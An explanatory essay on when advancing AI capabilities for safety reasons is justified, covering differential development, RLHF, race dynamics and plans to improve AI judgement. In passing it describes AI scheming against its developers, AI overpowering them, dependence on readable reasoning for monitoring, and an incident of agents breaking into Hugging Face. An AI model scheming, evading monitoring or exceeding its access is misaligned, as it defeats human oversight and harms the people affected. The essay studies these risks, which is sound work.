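# Advancing AI capabilities for the sake of safety: when to trust the argument

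## What is capabilities research done for safety?

Capabilities research is work that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Some people who do this work also fear that advanced AI could do serious harm, even cause human extinction, and they defend particular advances by arguing that those advances make the world safer. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate more highly. Alignment researchers worked on RLHF for the sake of safety, and it was later used in commercial chatbots. Critics think such work mostly makes dangerous systems arrive sooner.

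### The terms

Making a chatbot better at arithmetic is capabilities research, and so is halving the cost of running it. *Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, such as training the chatbot to admit when it does not know an answer instead of inventing one. Alignment is the largest part of AI safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for machine-learning researchers, also includes other kinds of work in safety research: making systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, monitoring them for hidden dangers, and reducing risks in the institutions around them.

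Much research improves both safety and general capability, and is usually called *dual-use research*. Teaching a chatbot to check its work before it answers reduces the falsehoods that reach users, but also helps it manage harder tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that each kind of work can advance the other. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general body of data, makes models more accurate and has also made them more robust. Conversely, training a model on what users prefer tends to make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness includes accuracy, which is a capability, as well as honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right). On this view, researchers who want a clear gain in safety would do better to work on honesty and calibration.

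*Timelines* are estimates of how long it will take AI to reach a given level. Someone who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 has shorter timelines than someone who expects it in 2050. People in the field also say that some work "shortens timelines", meaning that it makes AI actually reach that level sooner.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the person or organisation had not acted. For example, a baker who takes a job in a town adds nothing to the town's bread supply if the next applicant would have baked just as much.

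### From Bostrom's principle to a test for research

The idea behind most defences of this kind of work is older than today's AI. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) surveyed the ways humanity might destroy itself or permanently ruin its prospects. He thought that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere could end humanity.

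People can influence, to some extent, how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could acquire the means of attack. The term dates from this paper, but the concept is older, as Michael Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*.

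Bostrom thought superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human, was especially worth promoting rather than delaying. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually in any case, and that its early arrival would reduce other risks, since it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between destructive nanotechnology and the defences against it. So the first statement of the principle already contained an argument for advancing AI for safety's sake. The argument works only if superintelligence will come regardless and extra years would not leave people much better prepared for superintelligence itself. Bostrom also considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, with one lasting exception: if a country "we identify as responsible" made them, its lead was an advantage.

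Others then applied the principle to AI research. LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress*, a reference entry on a forum with a long interest in AI risk, credits Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon with widening it from technologies to knowledge of every kind. For AI, their version recommends that progress on safety outpace progress on capability, so that safe superhuman systems are built before arbitrary ones. The entry lists faster computers, more efficient algorithms and large datasets as progress that increases risk, and computer security, physical confinement of AI systems and work on their goals as progress that reduces it. According to the entry, faster computers would help a careful developer too, but that developer needs both a powerful AI and a theory of how to make it friendly, while an unfriendly AI requires only the power. General progress therefore raises the risk unless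 the theory keeps up.

Whole fields are fairly easy to sort in this way, but single research projects are harder, and Hendrycks and Mazeika tried to supply a method for them. A model that scores higher on some measure of safety may have become safer while otherwise staying the same, or it may have become more capable in general, with the safety score rising as a by-product. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this general gain a *capabilities externality*, and they regard its overall effect as unclear because greater intelligence can help or harm safety. They recommend measuring both how far a method improves the safety goal and how far it improves things that go along with general ability, such as scores in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A project passes if it improves the balance between the two. More cautious researchers can look for methods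 that leave general capability roughly unchanged.

One example is anomaly detection, a model's ability to notice that an input is unlike anything it saw in training. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones also tend to be better at this. Somebody who simply builds a more accurate classifier can therefore report a safety gain, but the field's general progress would have brought that gain anyway. Some methods improve anomaly detection without changing accuracy much, and only those count as differential progress.

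Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire that researchers could use to examine their own papers, and some did. One question is how the work improves safety more than general capabilities. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) answers that its authors intentionally removed all capabilities ideas from the paper. *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and steering a model's internal states, answers that the underlying model stays fixed and the method merely nudges its behaviour. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on learning from specialists' feedback, acknowledges that better reward modelling, which means predicting what people will approve of, may lead to capability gains in leading systems and so hasten existential risk.

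These researchers are assessing their own work, and writing an answer is much easier than producing a measurement. *Safetywashing* (2024) is named after the practice of presenting capability advances as safety progress, using measures that rise with both. It proposes that anyone introducing a new safety evaluation be required to report how closely its scores track general capability, and that developers claim better safety only where they have made differential progress.

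The question "does this advance alignment more than capabilities?" was at first a background consideration, according to *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI. He says it became more important as effective altruism gained influence. Members of that movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, justified lines of research fairly directly by their expected consequences. Ngo thinks that alignment researchers then did so much to advance capabilities that the distinction between the two kinds of research lost most of its meaning. A commenter on the first post in Ngo's series challenged that view by asking what the ratio of alignment to capabilities progress would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research.

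Bostrom's principle is also not quite the same as the later test. He wanted protection to be in place before the danger arrived. Even if the ratio measured on today's models is favourable, the protection may still not be ready in time.

### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the case for advancing a capability for safety's sake needs five claims:

1. The capability helps safety work.
2. It helps safety work more than it helps dangerous progress.
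3. The benefit would not have come soon anyway.
4. People will keep the conditions placed on its use.
5. The benefit arrives in time to outweigh the time lost.

The argument depends on the conditions in the fourth claim, such as a promise to keep a method private or to pause at some level of capability. If a developer publishes a method without conditions, the fourth claim no longer applies, and the second claim must hold for unrestricted use by everyone.

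An invented example illustrates each claim. A team worried about AI finds a way for a language model to keep track of very long records. The team wants to give the method to safety auditors, who could then have one AI read months of another AI's activity logs and flag anything suspicious. In a trial, auditors using the method find 40 of 50 planted faults, up from 25 before. This shows that the capability helps safety work, which is all a trial of this sort can establish.

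The same method lets a model process an entire software project at once, which helps engineers, including those who build the next generation of AI. Whether auditing gains more than AI development depends on how many people use the method for each purpose and how much it speeds them up, but the trial measured only the auditors.

Now suppose that two other companies are four months away from the same discovery. The team has given the auditors a four-month head start, which is worth something but much less than the team may have imagined. The harm is also smaller, because the engineers would have had the method four months later anyway. Anyone who excuses the harm by saying "it was coming anyway" has to discount the benefit equally. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the same reasoning to argue against such projects altogether. Plenty of people already work on general capabilities, they say, so safety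 researchers can leave that work to others and use the results. Their argument is weaker for a capability that few customers will pay for, since nobody else may be in a hurry to build it.

If no rival is close, the team's promises matter more. The team might promise to license the method only to auditors, but eighteen months later its employer might need revenue, and the managers might put the method into a general coding assistant. The balance of benefits and risks would then be that of an ordinary commercial release, however favourable it was under the promise.

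The last item is time. If wide use of the method brings dangerous systems forward by a year, and better auditing saves safety researchers six months of work, the researchers end up six months worse off. If the figures were reversed, the argument might succeed, but the auditing tools would still have to be ready before the systems they are meant to audit. For example, a tool that needs three years of trials is of little use for auditing a system that is two years away.

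The argument needs all five claims to be true, so fair confidence in each is not enough. If each claim independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real claims of this sort are not independent. Some failures are also more harmful than others. A project is largely redundant if its benefit was coming anyway, but it may do damage if its conditions no longer hold.

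Going through all this for every project is slow and involves a lot of guesswork, so people look for shortcuts. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that is right often enough to be worth following without working out each case. Bostrom offered one in the same paper, to maximise the chance that humanity avoids existential disaster, but called it a prima facie suggestion with no absolute validity. "Do capabilities research if it is aimed at safety" would be another. A *toy model* is a deliberately simple model used to reason about a complicated situation, such as the sum of six months gained and twelve lost. *Galaxy-brained* is a mocking word for a long, clever chain of reasoning that ends in a conclusion common sense rejects, often one its author already wanted. In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) grades styles of argument by how hard they are to abuse in this way.

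The argument "this technology may kill everyone, so I should help build it faster" could be correct in a particular case if the five claims are true of that case, even though it sounds galaxy-brained. But a researcher's good intentions mainly affect what they choose to build and what they first use it for, while most of the argument depends on rivals, employers, customers and timing. The question is whether "aimed at safety" is still a reliable sign that capability work will help.

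## Why would people worried about AI advance its capabilities?

People who fear advanced AI have given four main reasons for working on its capabilities. Some want systems capable enough to be worth studying. Some doubt that anyone can separate capabilities research from alignment research in practice. Some think that certain kinds of AI are safer than the alternatives and should be built first. Others think that somebody will build advanced AI regardless, so it should be somebody careful. Many defenders of capabilities work rely on more than one of these reasons.

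### Alignment research needs something to study

Kaj Sotala (2022) made this case in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*, a post on LessWrong, where he thought most people took the opposite view. He had once researched AI strategy, including how quickly an AI might become superintelligent and what could lead to disaster. Nearly everything in that research depended on what artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would look like, so one wrong assumption about it might make a whole paper worthless. He eventually gave up the work because it seemed too early to do it usefully.

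Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, gave safety researchers more useful systems to study. By 2022 the safety group Redwood Research was studying language models because it expected some of their problems to resemble those of later systems. Sotala argued that if the deep learning era had started later and been shorter, groups like Redwood would have had less time to study such models. He also expected capabilities research to go more slowly in 2022 than it would later, when more computing power would be available, so an early start would give safety researchers more time.

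One of Sotala's examples was InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. When people asked it questions it couldn't answer, it produced confident nonsense, which several compared to a student bluffing through an exam essay. This gave researchers a real case to examine, and it gave developers with no interest in safety a commercial reason to fix the fault. Sotala did not expect InstructGPT alone to teach anyone much about deception, but he expected further advances to bring more small lessons of this kind, which might eventually add up. Some capabilities that AI still lacked could also be part of the solution, since an AI needs a good understanding of what a person wants in order to truly help them.

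Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check), gave another reason in a 2026 comment on *What just happened?*. Ngo had criticised Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, for working on RLHF at OpenAI when his theoretical proposals were more ambitious. One ambitious proposal at the time was debate, in which AI models argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Marks thought it would have been a mistake to skip RLHF, because if debate improved a model's answers, researchers who had never studied RLHF could not tell whether the improvement came from the arguing or only from the human ratings.

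Commenters on Sotala's post doubted that capability advances teach people much. One compared AI experiments to trying a new engine design and finding that it runs better or worse than expected. To learn why, engineers would have to open the engine and fill it with thermometers and pressure gauges, and most capabilities researchers never attempt the equivalent. Sotala replied that you need the engine before you can put sensors in it.

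Another commenter said that speeding up capabilities is like making every alignment researcher hibernate for several years, which is plainly worse than letting them work. He allowed an exception if early capabilities research made the later development of AGI more gradual, but he doubted it would. Someone else illustrated the trade-off with made-up numbers, in which researchers have either ten years, with the kind of system that will become AGI available only in the last two, or six years with it available throughout. The shorter schedule is then better if a year without that system is worth less than half a year with it. That may well be true of experiments on trained models, but mathematical work on how rational agents behave probably loses much less without the system.

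The argument is also a stronger reason to study existing systems than to build new ones. One commenter thought in 2022 that safety researchers already had plenty to do with the language models of the time. Researchers now have much more capable models, so anyone who wants a further advance for this reason should be able to name something they cannot study without it.

### Visible problems and hidden ones

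Another objection concerns which problems this research solves. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed until it is solved. One example is a chatbot that tells customers how to make poison. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well allow deployment without a solution. Dai's list *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes the tendency of people who are trying to do good to neglect risks, and the need for AI to be competent at philosophy before anyone relies on it for safety research. He thinks solving highly legible problems does little to reduce existential risk and may increase it, because it brings AGI closer, as capabilities research does.

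Raemon, a commenter on *What just happened?*, used this distinction against Marks. Companies already want to solve legible problems. Sooner or later they have an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Executives and politicians then take notice, and researchers have a concrete case to study. Raemon argued that they would have about the same amount of time to learn from the incident whether it happened early or late. Working on legible problems early mainly leaves fewer years before the incident for people to think about the problems no customer will pay to solve.

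For example, suppose engineers need two years to fix a fault once it becomes obvious. If safety-minded researchers speed up AI progress so that the fault becomes obvious in 2027 instead of 2030, the repair still takes two years, but the people working on hidden problems lose three years. Raemon thinks that, by default, commercially useful safety work is "probably worse than useless", although he accepts that arguments about overhang, company culture or government might change the answer in particular cases.

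Another commenter replied that Raemon had conflated two standards of visibility. A fault may be obvious enough for a company to want it fixed, but it must be far more obvious before the whole world agrees to wait for the repair. If nobody waits, the next generation of systems might arrive eighteen months later, before the two-year repair is finished, so starting early would have been valuable. The commenter did accept a weaker version of the objection. Legible problems already attract money and effort, so one more person working on them probably makes less difference than they imagine, and making hidden problems visible is likely to be worth more.

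This reply seems right, but it only justifies work on problems that companies notice yet the world does not stop for. Solving visible problems may also make hidden ones worse. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* gave RLHF as an example. As Sotala had described, people can only reward answers that look good to them, so with enough training a model may learn to look right where it is wrong. One of his readers objected that the same reasoning would prove that no human really cares about anyone else, since people also reward each other for seeming friendly.

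Ngo also questions learning from today's systems because "safe" means something different for each generation. A current model may be safe simply because it is unable to seize power, while a later one would have to be unwilling or well guarded. Marks agreed that the reasons change, but he thinks people can still move from one generation to the next, using lessons and help from earlier systems. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably measure how close an AI is to taking over, so the plan could appear to be working until it failed.

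### No natural line between the two kinds of research

Marks also argued that capabilities and alignment are not naturally separate subjects, so anyone who studies one will keep running into questions about the other. For instance, a researcher who wants to know why a model invents facts soon needs to know how it stores and recalls true ones, which is also useful to anyone trying to build a more knowledgeable model. Marks thinks alignment researchers who avoid such questions make it hard for themselves to do good science. Researchers who study them but keep the results secret also hold science back.

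Ngo is closer to this position than his criticism of the field might suggest. He does not want to restrict what researchers may ask, and he gave up on the distinction after trying for some time to rescue it. He would prefer people to investigate and try to explain surprising things instead of asking whether a technique will work in the short term. He is even happy with research on double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows, although he considers the topic much more relevant to capabilities.

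Marks and Ngo draw different conclusions from the lack of a clear line between safety and capabilities research. Marks sees no reason to turn down useful safety work because it has side effects on capabilities. Ngo thinks that calling a project "alignment research" no longer gives anyone reason to expect it to be good for the world. Both conclusions follow. If nobody can separate the two kinds of research, knowing that a project is aimed at safety isn't enough to tell whether it is good, so each project needs some other evidence in its favour.

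Michael Nielsen has argued that practical alignment work speeds up AI a great deal. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to post offensive messages, and Nielsen thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved the same way, newspapers would still be treating AI as a minor story. He compares alignment techniques to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so without these mechanisms there would be no nuclear threat. An obedient AI system likewise appeals more to customers and investors, worries governments less, and gives other developers something reliable to build on.

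This leads to what Nielsen calls an alignment dilemma. Concerned researchers who do practical alignment work help bring about systems they expect to be extremely dangerous, but if they refuse, they give up what may be humanity's only chance of learning to build safe ones. Nielsen does not oppose the work outright.

Marks accepts much of this. He thinks alignment progress will inevitably make AI easier to sell, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. But he thinks this is far from enough to show that the work is harmful. In his view, developers compete mainly on intelligence, and very clever models are valuable even when they are not especially well aligned. Another commenter disagreed and called alignment a main bottleneck. The commenter argued that a company that cannot make its current model behave cannot deploy it, and so has less profit, less investment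 and less money for the next model.

These two views may describe different stages. A model that insults customers or ignores instructions is hard to sell, however intelligent it is. Once it behaves tolerably, buyers may care more about what it can do. If so, the work that first made language models usable would have sped up AI development far more than the same kind of work does today. A researcher now could therefore have a better case for doing that work than one in 2020.

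Marks drew a comparison with engineers who work on weapons targeting during a war, hoping to spare civilians but knowing that they will also make their army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and moved it to 1905, imagining a group that wants to prevent a great war and warns about modern weapons so persuasively that several governments set up departments to develop them. Leading members then join those departments and make the weapons accurate enough to attract enormous investment. Each improvement might still save civilians, but Ngo thinks the group can no longer work towards preventing the war, because nobody can tell its sincere members from those making excuses.

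### Hurrying the safer kind of AI

Bostrom's principle of speeding up protective technologies can also apply within AI, if some ways of building it are safer than others. Christiano made an argument of this sort in 2023 about language-model agents, programs that repeatedly use a language model to plan a task, carry out the steps and check the results. Such an agent does much of its reasoning in ordinary text, so a person can read the plan and stop the agent before it does something harmful. Each step is also small enough to check. The alternative he had in mind was a system trained end to end to get results, whose reasoning happens in numbers that nobody can read. If both were equally capable, most people would rather supervise the language-model agent.

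Christiano therefore thought it acceptable, and probably helpful, for people to get better at building these agents. He also argued, in a passage that Ngo quotes, that weak, neglected agents were "dry tinder", because heavy investment would come later and quickly produce all the easy improvements. This second argument, about overhang, does not depend on the agents being safe.

Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, remembers various people there arguing that language models were a safer route than the company's own approach, which relied on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error for reward. He also recalls a secretive group at DeepMind that trained AIs to control virtual characters in simulated worlds. Some colleagues nicknamed it the "danger team". For a while the group was building a huge game world called Gaia, where agents were meant to develop intelligence somewhat as animals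 did, by hunting and eating each other. A commenter on Sotala's post gave a similar project, a giant simulator of evolution, as an example of capabilities research that would produce an opaque system very hard to align.

Marks thinks they were right. He says present systems could cause great damage but mostly don't. They produce text that roughly describes their thoughts, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved. He believes all three advantages probably owe a lot to the decision to build AI out of language models. Monitoring will work only as long as developers keep the text readable and it continues to reflect what the model is doing.

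Ngo objects that language models turned out to be "a crucial bottleneck on AI capabilities", so people who sped them up were supplying what powerful AI had been missing. As far as he knows, nothing came of Gaia. The argument compares two routes, which is only useful if the more dangerous one was making progress. If simulated worlds would have taken another twenty years to produce anything alarming, then speeding up language models brought powerful AI forward without replacing a dangerous technology with a safer one.

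Marks's points still have some merit. Trial-and-error training might eventually have produced powerful AI, and AI that came later in a form nobody could read might have been worse. Ngo himself says the argument could have been sound given what people knew. But he suspects it was mostly an excuse, because alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all scaled up language models and then applied RLHF to them, an odd choice for anyone afraid of reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because someone could reasonably fear agents that learn by hunting each other in a simulation and be much less afraid of a chatbot that learns from people's ratings.

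It does show that the favoured kind of AI may not stay separate from the feared kind. Once language models worked, developers could add reinforcement learning to them, and the people who had promoted language models as an alternative could not prevent it. The choice between routes also has to be made in time. A commenter on Sotala's post thought that the most valuable alignment research would identify which capabilities people ought to develop, but that it would be useful only if the answer came before somebody had developed the wrong ones.

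### If someone will build it anyway

The last reason assumes that advanced AI is coming whatever any one group does. A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that the people who build AI will shape it, so they should be people who care about the danger. Suppose that fifteen years ago everyone worried about AI had refused to do anything that might bring advanced AI closer. Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Nvidia and many university researchers would have continued, more slowly and with less focus. The worried people would now be complete outsiders when they talked to politicians, and no head of an AI company would ever have warned the public about extinction. If the outsiders did find a solution to alignment, the companies would have little reason to listen to them.

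OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a version of this argument based on defence, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. He argues that other people's AI will be dangerous, and that protecting infrastructure or stopping rogue agents will require powerful, aligned AI. He calls this the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes.

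Some people did hold back ideas that could advance AI, and what followed partly supports the belief that others would develop them anyway. According to Ngo, a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering, more than a year before it became common. He understands that she avoided publicising it because she worried about speeding up AI. In early 2023 a research group in Prague, Alignment of Complex Systems, discussed how language models were limited by having no space to work things out, and how surrounding software could make them better at acting on their own. One member says the group wrote nothing about these ideas because they would obviously advance capabilities. Other people developed both ideas anyway. However, these cases do not show how much time the silence gained, and they are weak evidence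 of what would happen if a whole field kept quiet.

Ngo does not know how the ChatGPT team justified its launch in safety terms, but he expects they thought another company would release something similar if they did not. His main objection is that the most likely other companies also employed researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and who justified their work in the same way. He calls this a colossal failure of coordination. Two careful developers may each be willing to wait if the other waits, but if each expects the other to go ahead, both will, and each can then cite the other's decision as proof that waiting was hopeless.

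Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the debate method, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where leading scientists had paid little attention to language models. In an account by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that Ngo quotes, Irving warned his new colleagues that they needed to do better, and in 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model. Dario Amodei led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Ngo says that Amodei's early racing at OpenAI did much to create the problem that Anthropic now claims to be solving by racing. In a companion essay, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026), Ngo warns that the alignment community may be trusting Anthropic too much, as it once trusted OpenAI.

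The strength of this objection depends on what the less cautious developers would have done. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, thinks that only OpenAI could have set off the race to build enormous language models. Ngo disagrees, because computing power was getting cheaper and others would eventually have tried it. If Ngo is right, the original argument is partly true. If Google or Meta would have built the same systems a few years later, careful people could have delayed those systems by holding back, but could not have prevented them.

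Another commenter on *What just happened?* described the argument as a kind of accounting fraud, because its supporters discount the harm as inevitable but don't discount the benefit in the same way. A defender answered that a safety-minded laboratory has to keep up with the leaders to have any influence. This may be true, but it means the laboratory must advance capabilities as fast as its least careful serious rival. The laboratory may also be adding to the pressure on that rival.

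Marks works at Anthropic but does not rely on this reason. He thinks that helping a favourite developer get ahead is very unlikely to be the best thing a person can do for the world, and that one more safety-minded employee on Anthropic's capabilities side would have little influence. He suggests joining an independent evaluator, a government institute or a safety team instead. To check his own motives, he asks whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have his results. If so, he is probably not working just to put Anthropic ahead. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work reveals details of how Anthropic trains its models and some would help competitors commercially.

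## Should AI be made better at the skills alignment research needs?

The arguments so far treat AI mostly as something for researchers to study, or for careful companies to build first. By 2026 alignment researchers were also discussing AI that does the research itself. If AI will soon do that research, perhaps people who worry about AI should improve the skills that the work needs and AI lacks. People who propose this usually mean *conceptual reasoning*, or reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check against a known truth. A programmer can run a test to see whether an AI has fixed a bug, but a researcher has no test for whether some definition of honesty would still make sense for an AI far cleverer than its makers, and a wrong answer may look as good as a right one.

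### Bringing safety work forward

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny made a detailed case for this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026. They ask when people should hand AI nearly all the work of managing AI risk, including aligning the next systems, dealing with rival projects and choosing a strategy. They would much rather have more time. But if a developer is in a rush and can't get more time, they think handing over the work is probably the best option left, and that the developer should use an AI only slightly more capable than the work requires.

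They prefer a weaker AI because people can oversee it more easily and because it is less likely to be *scheming*, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. But companies have the strongest reasons to improve skills that sell or that speed up their own research. An AI that programs brilliantly but has poor judgement might have to become far more capable overall before its judgement was good enough for safety work, and by then it would be more dangerous.

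Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want to change the order in which skills arrive. Suppose that AI able to run a company's technical research would arrive in 2028, AI able to overpower its developers in 2029, and AI with enough judgement to take over safety research in 2030, which would be too late. If targeted training brought the last of these forward to late 2028 without changing the other dates, it would have some months to work on safety before AI could overpower its developers. Greenblatt and Stastny want to avoid hastening the dangerous milestones, but they admit that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

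The skills on their list include messy conceptual work, spotting safety problems in advance and making strategic decisions where feedback is poor. They suggest training AI on tasks that need this kind of judgement but can still be scored, such as forecasting, or games in which the player is very unsure how the world works. Developers could then find out which tasks improve the skills they want, and train on more of those. Where tasks can't be scored, developers could pay people for examples and feedback, even at great expense.

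They find two other improvements much less attractive. They think that making AI more useful in general would clearly speed up AI progress. They also advise against working early on AI's ability to run huge projects for the equivalent of many years. A full handover would need this ability, but they think it would directly speed up capabilities research when going slowly might be crucial.

Greenblatt and Stastny think a reasonable target is for the AI to match the judgement of top human experts, since an AI that started well could improve its own judgement and alignment. They guess that, after a good start, the AI would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks if it had a lead of about a month over outside dangers. This estimate doesn't include the chance of getting the good start, which is most of the difficulty.

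### Scoring arguments when nobody knows the answer

Redwood also hosts a team that works directly on conceptual reasoning. On Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, the team says it plans to measure and improve the skill through *elicitation*, which means getting more out of an existing model, for example by prompting it differently. The team's funding page on the site also mentions fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples. The team originally wanted AI assistants for research on acausal questions, which concern how agents that cannot communicate might still cooperate by reasoning about each other.

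In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined three tests of conceptual reasoning into one score. They hope AI will help people understand their situation, plan ahead and develop ways to reduce risk, but much of that work can't be corrected by practical experiments. Their main test, LMCA, contains 560 short texts that each take a position on a subject such as decision theory or AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against them, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Experts supplied 2,140 ratings of those arguments. A model rates the same arguments and is scored on how closely its ratings match the experts'.

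This is a clever way to work around the missing answers, because two philosophers who disagree about free will can still agree that a particular objection misses the point. But it tests whether a model can judge an argument, which may be easier than producing a good one. It also rewards agreement with the experts, so a model that noticed something they had all missed would lose marks. Each argument has fewer than one and a half ratings on average, so many scores depend on a single person's opinion.

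In MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page from a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, the team concedes that many of the relevant skills, such as coding and some kinds of forecasting, are "the same skills that cause AI risk", and that companies already work on them. The team wants to concentrate on improvements that are good for the future on balance, so it has to find the part of conceptual reasoning that companies would neglect. Two of the six people who introduced the index work at Anthropic, so at least one leading developer can presumably use it as early as anyone.

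### AI that advises people to stop

Wei Dai, who distinguished between legible and illegible safety problems, previously wanted to make AI better at philosophy so that it could help align its successors, but he came to think this might be too hard. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), he suggests making AI better at strategy instead. Like philosophy, high-level strategy gets little feedback from reality, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and an AI might build on simpler kinds of strategy that are easier to train.

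A strategically competent AI might realise that *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, is too dangerous because nobody can yet align the results. It could then advise people to pause this research worldwide and help them arrange the pause. Other writers had proposed that AIs should refuse to do capabilities research, but Dai prefers AIs that work with people through argument and advice.

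Dai warns that the plan could backfire, because being better at strategy would help an unaligned AI take over. The whole proposal therefore depends on the AI being aligned, and he offers it for people who are fairly confident that AI of roughly human ability will be aligned but are worried about what comes later.

One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they cannot coordinate the world. An AI might manage it because it would have more influence, but that influence would also make an unaligned AI dangerous. Another commenter worried that companies would train AIs out of giving accurate warnings about further progress. Greenblatt and Stastny similarly worry that a company might ignore its AI's advice to slow down, or might order the AI to go as fast as possible.

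Other readers doubted that strategic skill needed special effort, because they expected it to improve along with general ability. If they are right, working on it directly would only make it arrive sooner. A possible compromise is to build tools that help groups of people plan and coordinate better. Such tools might be less useful to a rebellious AI, although they would also help companies plan their research.

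### Less convincing nonsense

Abram Demski, a mathematically minded alignment researcher, made a case for this kind of work before the conceptual reasoning project published its index. He had tried to use AI for his own research and kept getting proofs that looked fine at first but assumed, somewhere in the middle, what they were meant to prove. With newer models, the faults were harder to find. He feared that AI was becoming convincing faster than it was becoming truthful.

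This sort of output is called *slop*, and the danger is that an AI will produce an impressive plan for controlling superintelligence, a company will believe it, and everybody will find out too late that it doesn't work. AI has improved greatly at mathematics since Demski complained about its proofs, but the software that can check a formal proof can't check whether a safety plan has overlooked something important.

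Demski imagined a method that makes a model apply what it knows in one context wherever else it is relevant. In his scenario, if the inventor keeps the method secret, two years later a powerful model persuades people to adopt bad safety measures. If the inventor publishes it, AI progresses faster, but the model judges its own safety proposals realistically. He compared the choice to deciding whether to give magic shoes to a teenager who keeps running near cliffs. The shoes would make the teenager faster, but would also improve their reactions and even their wisdom.

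Demski accepts that work against slop will probably speed up AI, but he thinks the companies are racing anyway and wants them to make fewer mistakes while they do it. His claim differs from Greenblatt and Stastny's because it could be true even if the method helped capabilities research as much as safety research. But it depends on the companies listening. Demski agreed that if they would carry on despite warnings from their own AI that it was unsafe, sharing almost any useful idea with them would be a mistake.

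A critic replied that an AI that produces slop is an AI that does not work very well. He thought it would stop producing slop once it could form correct, coherent ideas about complicated subjects, and that this ability is also the main thing AI needs before it becomes dangerously superintelligent. A reader defending Demski had imagined bringing helpful capabilities forward by three days and dangerous ones by one. The critic thought both would come forward by the same amount, so hurrying would gain safety researchers nothing.

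Demski's best answer was that developers can improve an AI's capabilities by trial and error, but can't test safety plans on a superintelligence that way. An AI can propose a hundred ways to improve itself, most of them nonsense, and its developers can try them all and keep those that raise its score. An AI with poor judgement could therefore be good at making AI more powerful in the short run while remaining bad at working out whether the result was safe. Greenblatt and Stastny make the related point that, in long projects, small advances in capability are often easy to evaluate separately.

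This is a good reason to think that alignment research needs conceptual skill more than capabilities research does, but capabilities research may still need a lot of it. Researchers can try a hundred ideas if each takes an hour on one machine, but if each takes a month and a large part of a company's computing power, they need conceptual skill to choose which few to try.

### Two fields with the same bottlenecks

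Another critic's argument about the whole family of proposals starts from this overlap. People complain that AI is bad at alignment research because it is unreliable on messy questions and on tasks with no known answer, but these weaknesses also limit its use in ordinary AI research. Fixing them for alignment is likely to speed up both kinds of research, although the critic grants that alignment probably needs more philosophy.

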